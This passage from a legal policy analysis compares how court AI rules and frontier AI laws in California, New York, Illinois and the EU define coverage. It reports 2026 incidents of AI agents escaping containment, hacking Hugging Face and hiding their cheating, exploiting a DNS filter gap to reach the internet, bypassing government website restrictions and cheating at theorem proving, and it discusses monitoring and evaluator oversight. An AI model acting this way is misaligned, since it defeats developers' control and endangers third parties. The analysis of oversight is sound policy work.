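Researchers would need a sample of about 9,400 briefs, which software could check, to detect an order that halved the errors. They would need about 70,000 to detect one that cut errors by a fifth. Real studies would need more, because briefs by the same lawyer or in the same case tend to share their faults, and a before-and-after design adds uncertainty. The last row might describe self-represented litigants, whose errors seem to be more common, so researchers could probably measure an order's effect on them first. A finding of "no effect" based on a few hundred briefs, as one court might collect in a year, would be very weak evidence that an order had failed.

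Disclosure would be easier to study. In the Northern District of Texas, a researcher could count the briefs that carry the required first-page disclosure and run an AI-text detector on the same briefs. If 18% showed AI text and 1% carried the disclosure, about one in 18 filers who used AI would have disclosed it, still a higher rate than the Federal Court of Canada's declarations imply or than He and Bu estimated for journals. The detector can't separate drafting from editing, but that would matter less here because both probably trigger the Texas rule.

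Courts could also run an experiment themselves. A clerk's office could send a one-page warning about fake citations to the parties in a randomly chosen half of its new cases, then compare the briefs that follow. Some judges would object to warning only half the parties, so the court could instead phase in the notice for everyone, choosing at random which judges' cases start first.

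## How laws on frontier AI define what they cover

Laws on frontier AI are aimed at the few companies that build the most capable models, whereas court rules on AI apply to anyone who files a paper. Most frontier AI laws identify these companies with a compute threshold, a set amount of computation used to train a model. Computation is measured in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as multiplying two decimal numbers. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 12 days to reach it. The European Union's main threshold is ten times lower, at 10²⁵.

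Drafters who define frontier models by a computation threshold avoid the trouble courts have had with phrases such as "capable of generating new content". They still had to decide whose computation counts, what happens when somebody changes a finished model, and whether to regulate a model that its developer never releases.

### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025), and it took effect on January 1, 2026. The law defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained using more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the text in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A foundation model is one that is trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. SB 53 therefore does not cover a system that only forecasts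 the weather, however much computation went into it.

The total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications". Fine-tuning is extra training on a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning is extra training by reward. Without this clause, a company could stay under the threshold by stopping its main run just short of it and doing the rest of the training afterwards.

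The Act's duties fall on the "frontier developer", defined as one that has used, or intends to use, enough computation to cross the threshold. Because intended use counts, the definition covers a company when it starts a large training run, before anyone knows what the model can do. It does not cover a company that makes small changes to someone else's frontier model.

SB 53 then sorts developers by revenue. Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, with basic facts such as the model's release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. A "large" frontier developer, which together with its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish and follow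 a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind, such as help in making a biological weapon or a model's escape from its developer's control.

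The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the state attorney general can sue for it. Lawmakers had cut the maximum from $10 million, according to a bill analysis from the California Legislature. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, and $1 million is at most 0.2% of any such company's annual revenue. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish the transparency report, but the Act sets no fine if it doesn't.

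The Act treats internal use more lightly than release. A model counts as deployed only when its developer makes it available to a third party other than an outside evaluator, so a company can use a new model in its own research for months without publishing anything about it. Large developers must still cover internal use in their frameworks and send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from it, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are confidential, which was a concession, since earlier versions of the bill would have made internal assessments public.

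The Act does not define "substantially modified." Each large developer must explain in its framework how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report. The developer in effect sets its own standard, but it must publish that standard in advance, and the state can fine it for departing from its framework.

A recent case shows how hard the reporting trigger can be to apply. In July 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that they tried to hide their cheating. Most of the Act's categories of critical safety incident require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially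 increased catastrophic risk, unless this happens in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI could argue that the exercise was such an evaluation. The state could reply that the exercise tested hacking skill and was not meant to elicit deception of the people running it. A company has to decide such questions itself to know whether the 15-day reporting deadline applies.

### New York and Illinois

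New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act began with a different definition. According to A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the version signed in December 2025 covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing. It also covered models distilled from them with more than $5 million of computing. Distillation uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with similar abilities. The duties applied to companies that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing in total.

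Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul found this text lacked "adequate specificity", and the legislature rewrote it in 2026. The amendment replaced the spending test with California's $500 million revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. It also removed the distillation clause and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The new text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's definitions almost word for word and takes effect on January 1, 2027.

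New York is still stricter in several ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing that one has happened. A large developer needs the state's agreement to report on internal use less often than quarterly. It must also file a disclosure statement naming its owners and contacts before it may "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state, so the duty applies even to a company whose model is still in training. One drafting flaw is that the clause fining unregistered companies $1,000 a day refers to "a large frontier model", a term the Act never defines.

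A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the system and may write rules to implement the Act. Governor Hochul announced its first full-time hire in September. She also raised the possibility of requiring safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The Act's rulemaking clause lets the office consider extra reporting and publication, but it doesn't clearly cover a mandatory safety device, so Hochul might need new legislation to require one.

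Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which also takes effect on January 1, 2027. It has the same 10²⁶ and $500 million thresholds and a nearly identical definition of catastrophic risk, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Its main addition is an annual compliance audit by an independent third party, which neither of the other states requires (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

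### The European Union's presumption

The EU's AI Act has two levels of duty for general-purpose models. The lower level requires documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. The Commission's *General FAQ* on the guidelines says that a model above that threshold may be too narrow to count, and one below it may be general enough. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

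The upper level is for models with "systemic risk", whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce their risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have such capabilities. Its provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that the model will meet it, and may argue that the model lacks such capabilities. The duties continue while the Commission considers the argument, and end if it agrees.

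The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of models above it. Better Regulation's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* (2024) lists the criteria, which include the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside a model), the quality or size of the training data, and the estimated cost of training. The EU has no revenue test at either level, so a start-up with no sales can be subject to all the duties.

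Duties usually begin when a provider places a model on the EU market. The Commission interprets this broadly to include using a model internally in a process that is essential to a product or service for others, or that affects people's rights in the EU. A bank that trains its own model to screen loan applications would be covered. A laboratory that uses a model only to speed up its own research has a better argument that it isn't covered, but the duty to notify can arise before anyone outside the laboratory has seen the model.

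The table compares the three main laws.

| | California | New York, from January 2027 | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁶ | Over 10²⁵ for systemic risk; 10²³ as a guide to whether a model is general-purpose |
| More training by the same company | Added to the total | Added to the total | Part of the same model |
| Changes by another company | No duties unless it uses over 10²⁶ itself | Same | New provider if it uses over a third of the original compute |
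| Revenue test | $500 million for the heavier duties | Same | None |
| Internal use before release | Confidential summaries | Confidential summaries; registration | Covered if essential to a service or affecting people's rights |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
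| Who can change the threshold | Legislature, on yearly advice | Legislature, on yearly advice from 2028 | Commission |

How each law can be updated may matter most over time. Article 51 of the AI Act, as reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, directs the Commission to amend the thresholds by delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation, as technology develops. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex, reports that the Commission prioritized a review of the compute threshold for the year and postponed work on the systemic-risk criteria. In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes, and lawmakers must pass a new statute to adopt them.

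### A model just below the line

Suppose a company with $2 billion in revenue trains a model with 9×10²⁵ operations and offers it in the United States and Europe. The model is below the threshold in California and New York, so neither state requires anything for it. In Europe it is at nine times the 10²⁵ threshold, and the company should have notified the Commission as soon as it knew the run would cross it.

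The company then adds 2×10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning, which brings the total to 1.1×10²⁶. California's and New York's laws now cover the model, and the company must publish a transparency report before or when it releases the improved version. If it had planned the extra training all along, it arguably became a frontier developer on the day the first run began. Little changes in Europe. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that the guidelines always treat later training by the original provider as part of the same model's life cycle, not as the creation of a new model.

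The result is different if another company does the extra training on a copy of the 9×10²⁵ model. The finished model still took 1.1×10²⁶ operations and arguably meets the American definition of a frontier model. But neither company used that much computation itself, so neither is a frontier developer and nobody owes the American duties.

In Europe the second company becomes a provider if it uses more than a third of the original computation, and a third here is 3×10²⁵. It has used 2×10²⁵, so it has no provider duties, although its extra training alone is twice the amount that creates a presumption of systemic risk. The result changes if the second company can't find out or estimate how much computation the original took. The law firm Freshfields explains that it must then compare its own training with a third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3×10²⁴. It has used six times that, so it would have all the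 systemic-risk duties for the modified model, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. A developer that keeps its compute figure secret can therefore expose companies that build on its model to duties they would otherwise avoid.

Distillation is the largest gap in the American laws. Suppose the first company has a much larger model, trained with 2×10²⁶ operations, and uses its answers to train a small one. Training the small model takes 5×10²⁴ operations and $8 million of computing. The small model might perform nearly as well as the large one on many tasks, but it isn't a frontier model in California or New York because its training used only a twentieth of the threshold. The company remains a frontier developer because of the large model, but it can release the small one without a transparency report. New York's first text would have covered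 the small model because its training cost more than $5 million.

The EU's presumption might cover the small model, because Recital 111 of the AI Act counts the generation of synthetic data, meaning training examples that a model produces, as part of training. If the small model's own training took 5×10²⁴ operations and the large model used 6×10²⁴ to write the examples, the total is 1.1×10²⁵ and the presumption applies. If the large model used only 2×10²⁴, the total is 7×10²⁴ and the provider owes the ordinary duties, unless the Commission designates the model for its capabilities.

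| Model | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| 9×10²⁵ | Outside | Systemic risk |
| Same company adds 2×10²⁵ | Covered | Systemic risk, same model |
| Another company adds 2×10²⁵ | Nobody owes the duties | Original provider still responsible; second company too if the original figure is unknown |
| Distilled model, 7×10²⁴ in total | Outside | Ordinary duties unless designated |
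| Distilled model, 1.1×10²⁵ in total | Outside | Systemic risk |

Lawmakers had reasons to drop the distillation clause. A company that trains a small model on text from the internet may not know how much of that text a frontier model wrote, and "similar capabilities" is much harder to apply than a numerical threshold. But a narrower clause could still have covered the easy case, in which a company deliberately distils its own model.

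### How a regulator would find a breach

Outsiders cannot tell from a finished model how many operations a company used to train it. California relies on published documents, incident reports and whistleblowers. If a company exceeds the threshold and publishes nothing, the attorney general must find out that it did so before enforcing the Act. The Act's new whistleblower protections cover employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the training cluster, and so knows the operation count, may not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law still applies.

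New York also publishes a list of registered developers, so a competitor or reporter can notice a missing name. Registration has opened, and on November 17, 2026 the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). Illinois's auditors will be a much stronger check because they will look inside the company, but they will audit only companies that already accept that the law covers them.

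The EU has gone furthest in enforcement. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to the market and impose fines (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Three weeks later, its AI Office sent providers their first formal information requests (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). A regulator that can demand training records can check whether a company is covered without waiting for the company to admit it.

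### The proposed ban on superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on September 3, 2026, has no compute threshold in its definition of superintelligence. The bill, which has not become law, would ban systems based on what they can do and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in place.

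*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by the bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two alternative ways. The first covers systems whose abilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The second covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government. The bill also lists "precursor" traits that would bring a system within the ban. The news site Common Dreams reports that the bill would prohibit programs able to subvert shutdown commands.

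In November 2026 an article in Reason argued that the ban would criminalise today's AI. The wording makes this a serious objection. Current models already do better than most people at many kinds of writing, coding and mathematics, so "match" is a low bar if it means matching an average adult, though a much higher one if it means matching the best expert in each field. The summary doesn't specify which humans count, how many tasks make a broad range, or how easy a modification has to be. Such gaps matter more here than in SB 53 because the penalties are up to 20 years in prison for individuals and a "corporate death penalty" for companies.

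The sponsors partly answer this criticism, because they mean the bill to cover some existing systems. They cited the Hugging Face attack when they announced it, and Casar argued that companies have already built models too powerful to control properly. A definition that exempted everything now in use would miss the sponsors' own example. The bill also provides a remedy short of destruction, since the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands or making unauthorised cyberattacks. That is a reasonable answer for the listed capabilities, but not for the comparison to human performance, because removing a general ability to reason would leave little of the product. In November Casar described a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. It would avoid the comparison with humans, but drafters would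 have to distinguish self-improving systems from the coding tools that AI researchers use every day.

### Compute, capability, company or risk

Drafters can define coverage by how much computation went into a model, what it can do, who built it or what harm it might cause. SB 53 includes criteria that can help them choose. When the Department of Technology recommends changes to the law's definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. The definitions must also stay accurate as the technology changes.

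The best argument for a compute threshold is that a company knows in advance how much compute it will use, because it has to budget for the chips. No one needs to run a test or predict a harm. The threshold's main weakness is accuracy. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations, so a fixed threshold gradually misses capable models, while cheaper chips push more ordinary models over it. Raising the threshold would exclude more of the ordinary models but also more of the capable ones.

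A definition based on capability is closer to what people fear than one based on compute. It would treat a distilled model like the larger model it imitates if both could do the same dangerous things. But a developer can't measure a model's capabilities until the model exists, and by then staff may already be using it. Tests can also miss abilities, and a company whose duties depend on a bad result has little reason to test thoroughly. SB 53 uses compute to decide which companies must write a framework, so coverage doesn't depend on the tests. It then requires those companies to set and assess their own capability thresholds in the framework.

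A company-based test suits duties that don't belong to any single model, such as guarding model weights (the numbers that training produces), controlling internal use and letting staff report concerns. It is also easier to check, at least for listed companies, which publish their revenue. But a company's revenue can lag behind its models' abilities. A laboratory that raises $3 billion, spends $1 billion on training and has sold $50 million of services falls outside the heavier tier in California and New York. New York's original spending test would have covered it. California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53's findings that smaller companies' models may come to pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need more legislation.

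A risk-based definition regulates models according to the harm they could cause. A small model built to design viruses could be more dangerous than a large chatbot, yet it would probably not meet either the foundation model test or the 10²⁶ test. But risk works poorly as the only test of whether a law applies, because a general-purpose model has no fixed use and its developer may not foresee the harmful one. Risk works better for deciding what a company must do once the law covers it, which is how all three states use it.

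The EU's combination handles the worked example best. The compute threshold gives early notice, companies can rebut the presumption for harmless models above it, and the Commission can designate dangerous models below it. However, a company whose model performs well but falls below the threshold can't know whether the Commission will designate it. The American states avoided this uncertainty but accepted gaps in what their laws cover.

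California's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027, the day the New York and Illinois laws take effect. If California's legislature changes its definition in response, the other two laws will not change with it, and companies that now face one American threshold could face two or three.

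## Which lessons from the courts carry over to frontier rules

California's legislature may soon reconsider how it defines a frontier model, and judges have been trying to define AI since 2023. Their experience suggests five lessons for drafters:

- Lists of named products go out of date quickly.
- Broad terms such as "any AI" catch trivial uses.
- A duty about the result lasts longer than a duty about the tool.
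- People rarely report their own AI use unless someone checks.
- Many inconsistent rules cost more to follow than one.

Few writers have tested these lessons on frontier laws. *Is Disclosure and Certification of the Use of Generative AI Really Necessary?* argues for technology-neutral rules in civil procedure. Most of the comparisons below are therefore inferences from the two sets of rules, not conclusions that judges or legislators have reached.

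### How courts and AI companies differ

The Federal Court of Canada alone receives almost 28,000 filings a year, while only a few companies train models large enough to fall under the American frontier laws. A fake citation wastes time and money, but a judge can strike the brief and the case goes on. Nobody can reverse the harms that California's law describes, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people.

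Court cases and frontier AI development also differ in who can find a breach. Avianca's lawyers could expose the fake cases themselves, but the records that show what a model did during training sit on the developer's computers. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government website holding Medicare statistics, but the authorities received no notice until September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records.

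Under Rule 11, courts punish lawyers after they file a bad paper. This suits courts because an opponent can find the mistake, the judge can correct it, and the penalty falls on the person who signed. A fine after a catastrophe would not undo the harm, and California's maximum fine is small for a large developer.

Few companies train frontier models, so a state could send an inspector to each one, which no court could do with law offices. Checks that would be far too expensive for courts may therefore be reasonable for frontier developers.

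### Names that go out of date

Judges at the Court of International Trade copied "Google Bard" from Vaden's order after Google had renamed the product. Frontier laws avoid this problem by using compute thresholds, but OpenAI's own safety rules refer to one of its models, Sol. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company began to require monitoring of all reinforcement learning and evaluations involving tools for models "of Sol capability or higher".

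The words "or higher" make this rule better than the judges' lists because they cover a stronger successor whatever its name. OpenAI still had to add to the rule. On August 7 it concluded that another model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities, and it extended the monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. An outsider would also struggle to apply the rule without knowing how OpenAI compares a new model with Sol.

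Lists may nevertheless work better for frontier models than for court filings. The judges' lists went out of date because judges rarely revisited their orders, whereas a regulator with its own staff could keep a list of a few dozen models current. A company whose model was on the list could not claim to be unsure whether the law covered it. The European Commission's power to designate individual models works similarly. But a regulator can't list a model it hasn't heard of, so a list suits duties on released models much better than duties on models still in training.

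### Broad words and few companies

Baylson's order, which covered AI used "in any way", required lawyers to disclose an ordinary Westlaw search. Legislators have also written definitions that are too broad. *AI Watermarking* (Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 bills and laws, mostly American, on identifying AI-generated content. One of them, H 5450, defined AI to include any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. Others defined AI as tools that create new content, which specialists would call generative AI, and six did not define it at all. This does not show that frontier laws have the same fault, because the collection stops in January 2025 and 36 of the 43 were bills that failed.

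The proposed ban on superintelligence is the closer parallel, because its test, a comparison with human performance, might cover products already on sale. The lesson from Baylson's order applies in full, and the consequences are worse because the penalty is prison rather than a struck brief.

A broad term does less damage when a rule covers few people or systems. When OpenAI paused work on its strongest systems in September 2026, the pause included "inference with tool-use (defined broadly)", as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company could use such a loose description of inference, which means running a model after training, because the pause covered only its most capable models. Baylson's order also described the activity broadly, but it applied to everyone who filed a paper in his cases.

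It may be safer for frontier rules to define the models narrowly and the activity broadly. A narrow list of activities makes it easier to misjudge where danger will arise, and each mistake could be serious. OpenAI admitted in August that its monitoring had concentrated on the uses it thought riskiest and had not covered all training and inference with tools.

Broad rules still impose burdens. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring needs extra computation equal to about 20% of the inference it monitors. That is a much heavier burden than adding a sentence to the top of a brief, so a legislator should have a reason for extending such a duty to smaller models.

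### The September pause

A lawyer's duty to read a case before citing it has not needed amending as chatbots have changed. The equivalent for AI companies would be a duty to prevent catastrophic harm, with liability for any that occurs. This duty would need no compute threshold or definition of a frontier model, and it would cover a small model built to design viruses. But it may apply only after the harm has happened.

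An incident on September 20, 2026 is a useful test. OpenAI was training an internal research model on search tasks, using a stored copy of the web to keep the model off the live internet. While working on a research question, the model found a gap in the filter on the domain name system, which turns website names into network addresses, and used it to reach a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and TechSpot reports that the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

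OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed on October 1, 11 days after the incident, with internet access blocked, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

A rule that applies only on release would not have covered any of this. OpenAI had not released the model and may never do so, because it decided not to continue training it. California's law covers more, but developers usually submit the required summaries of internal risk assessments only every three months, and the incident probably didn't require an urgent report because the model had only consulted a chatbot.

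A duty to prevent catastrophic harm would not have covered it either, for the same reason. The lesson from the courts still holds, because a lawyer who files a brief with a fake citation breaches Rule 11 before any judge relies on it and reaches a wrong judgment. The equivalent event at an AI company is a model getting out of its test environment. A duty to contain models would apply to that result whatever the model's name or design, and a company could breach it long before anyone was hurt.

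Even so, a containment duty punishes a failure after it happens, and a later escape might be irreversible, which is a reason to require some work before training begins. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published eight days after the incident, says structured safety documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The documentation is meant to provide a "safety case", a structured argument from evidence about risk. Other industries where failures can be deadly already use safety cases, though OpenAI accepts that it would be hard to make one as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

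The September run also shows the weakness of safety cases. OpenAI already had one, which assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The monitoring worked, but the model did reach the internet. A safety case can be as wrong as a lawyer's signature if nobody tests its assumptions. It is more useful than a signature after a failure, though, because OpenAI could identify which assumption was false, while a judge has nothing similar to examine in a bare promise that "a human checked."

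Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model shortly before release would not have caught the Hugging Face attack either, since the attack arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests models for signs that they work against their developers, adds that some of the worst risks may come from internal use, and that many risks depend as much on the procedures around a model as on the model itself. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion, since it was seeking a role as an evaluator inside AI companies.

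OpenAI has since extended its precautions to earlier stages. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The company now monitors all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026). Legislators could also divide duties by stage, requiring containment from the start of training and publication from release. These are still one company's practices, however, and it can change them without outside approval.

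### Outside evaluators

The Federal Court of Canada has received only a handful of declarations of AI use, which suggests that a duty to report achieves little when nobody checks. ICML's hidden test, by contrast, caught hundreds of reviews that broke its ban. Frontier laws also rely heavily on companies to report on themselves.

The lesson that self-reporting yields almost nothing doesn't carry over unchanged, because frontier companies have reasons to report that litigants lack. Everyone knows that OpenAI trains frontier models, whereas a lawyer can use a chatbot without anyone noticing. OpenAI has published embarrassing reports, including one about an internal model that posted a researcher's access token in a public code repository while trying to cheat at proving a theorem. The concern with frontier companies is whether their reports are prompt and complete, as the three-month silence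 about the Medicare website suggests.

An independent check would address that doubt, and two companies have admitted outsiders voluntarily. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced in October 2026 that it was giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets, so it hopes to narrow the gap between what the evaluators know about its systems and what it knows itself. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have workspace and equipment at Anthropic's offices. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't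 veto their conclusions but can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

When METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), it was free to state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR had the right to disclose the redactions, and it listed the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers can't check the conclusions, but they know what evidence is missing, whereas a judge reading a brief without an AI declaration may not know whether AI was used.

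OpenAI's arrangement is narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine their own safety controls, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks like contract work.

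The critics' main complaint is that the assessors' access falls short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objects that the assessors can't read the company's internal messages and that only two of the groups seem able to talk to employees. Apollo Research must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone the company hasn't approved in advance. Von Arx values interviews because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators have overlooked. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

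The rules on publication matter as much as access. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo Research's conclusions, but may not ask it to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research may say so. These terms protect OpenAI against rumour but also give it some control over the evidence against it, whereas Avianca's lawyers needed no such permission to tell Castel that they couldn't find the cases.

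The newsletter writer Gyges (2026) makes the most direct attempt to apply professional rules to frontier AI, in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had made a proposal in which he compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Gyges replies that a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. Gyges also applies the independence rules for accountants. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges thinks accountants with such connections might have to withdraw from an audit.

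Gyges wrote this in September, a month before Anthropic announced its terms, and those terms answer some of it. METR has since disclosed in a report how much Anthropic had removed, which a captive evaluator might have kept quiet about. Anthropic also says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate, and OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. But evaluators at both companies are still there by invitation, which is the main difference between them and bank supervisors. A legislature could change that by giving evaluators a legal right of access and adopting independence rules like those for auditors. Illinois has taken a step in this direction by requiring annual independent audits.

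### Several laws at once

In early 2024, a lawyer in Chicago could face three different AI rules in one federal district. Similarly, a frontier developer will soon face at least four laws, with different deadlines for reporting incidents.

OpenAI already maintains two overlapping documents. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* depends on the compute thresholds in the laws that apply to the company, while its older *Preparedness Framework* doesn't and may define catastrophic risk differently. Employees therefore have to know which definition applies to which decision. Legislators aren't to blame for all of the overlap, because OpenAI keeps the older framework partly to go beyond what the law requires.

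In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asked governments for "harmonized frameworks" on transparency and accountability. The company has an obvious interest in having fewer rules to follow, though the document also calls for stronger public institutions to evaluate models before deployment.

The lesson that inconsistent rules are a burden carries over only weakly. Each lawyer or litigant must find and read the right court order, often for a single small case. The heavier frontier duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, which can employ people to track four laws and can often satisfy them all by following the strictest. Differences between laws can also be useful. Illinois's audits may show whether auditors find problems that California's published documents don't reveal, and nobody could make that comparison if all the states had the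 same law.

Shared definitions and reporting forms would still be worthwhile, and states could adopt them while differing on how strict to be. When states define the same event differently, a company can be unsure whether it must report, which delays the report when speed matters. Different forms add work without adding information.

### One clause in three versions

Suppose a legislature wants a single short clause on dangerous AI. The versions below are illustrations, not text from an actual bill. The release clause is modeled on the early court orders, the harm clause on a duty that concerns only results, and the containment clause on the lessons that passed the tests above.

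| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Release clause | Anyone who releases ChatGPT, Claude or a similar AI system must declare that they have tested it for catastrophic risk. |
| Harm clause | A developer whose AI system contributes to a catastrophe must report it within 72 hours and pay for the damage. |
| Containment clause | Until it releases a model that takes more than 10²⁶ operations to train, a developer must list in advance every outside system the model may reach, report any other contact within 72 hours, and open its records to a state inspector. |

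Four cases show how differently they work:

| Case | Release clause | Harm clause | Containment clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unreleased research model reaches an outside chatbot, as in September | Not covered | Not covered | Covered, if its training takes more than 10²⁶ operations |
| A start-up puts a licensed chatbot in a recipe app | Probably covered | Covered only after a catastrophe | Not covered |
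| A company releases a small model distilled from its largest one | Probably covered | Covered only after a catastrophe | Not covered |
| A customer uses a released model to help make a biological weapon | Developer has already made its declaration and owes nothing more | Covered once the weapon causes a catastrophe | Not covered |

The release clause has most of the faults of the 2023 orders. The word "similar" leaves the recipe app's owner unsure whether the clause applies, much as Baylson's order left lawyers unsure whether it covered Grammarly. A regulator can't tell from the declaration whether the tests were any good. The clause also applies too late to cover the September incident.

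The harm clause needs no list, no threshold and almost no definition of AI, so it would age best. It is also the only clause that covers what customers do after release. But it gives a regulator no warning, and a company that caused a large enough catastrophe might not be able to pay for it.

The containment clause would have required OpenAI to report the September contact within three days, and an inspector could have compared the list with the training logs. The clause defines the model narrowly, which leaves out the recipe app, but its phrase "any other contact" is deliberately broad. Some reports would therefore be trivial, such as one about a program that fetched an update from an unlisted server. A regulator could probably handle them because there are so few developers.

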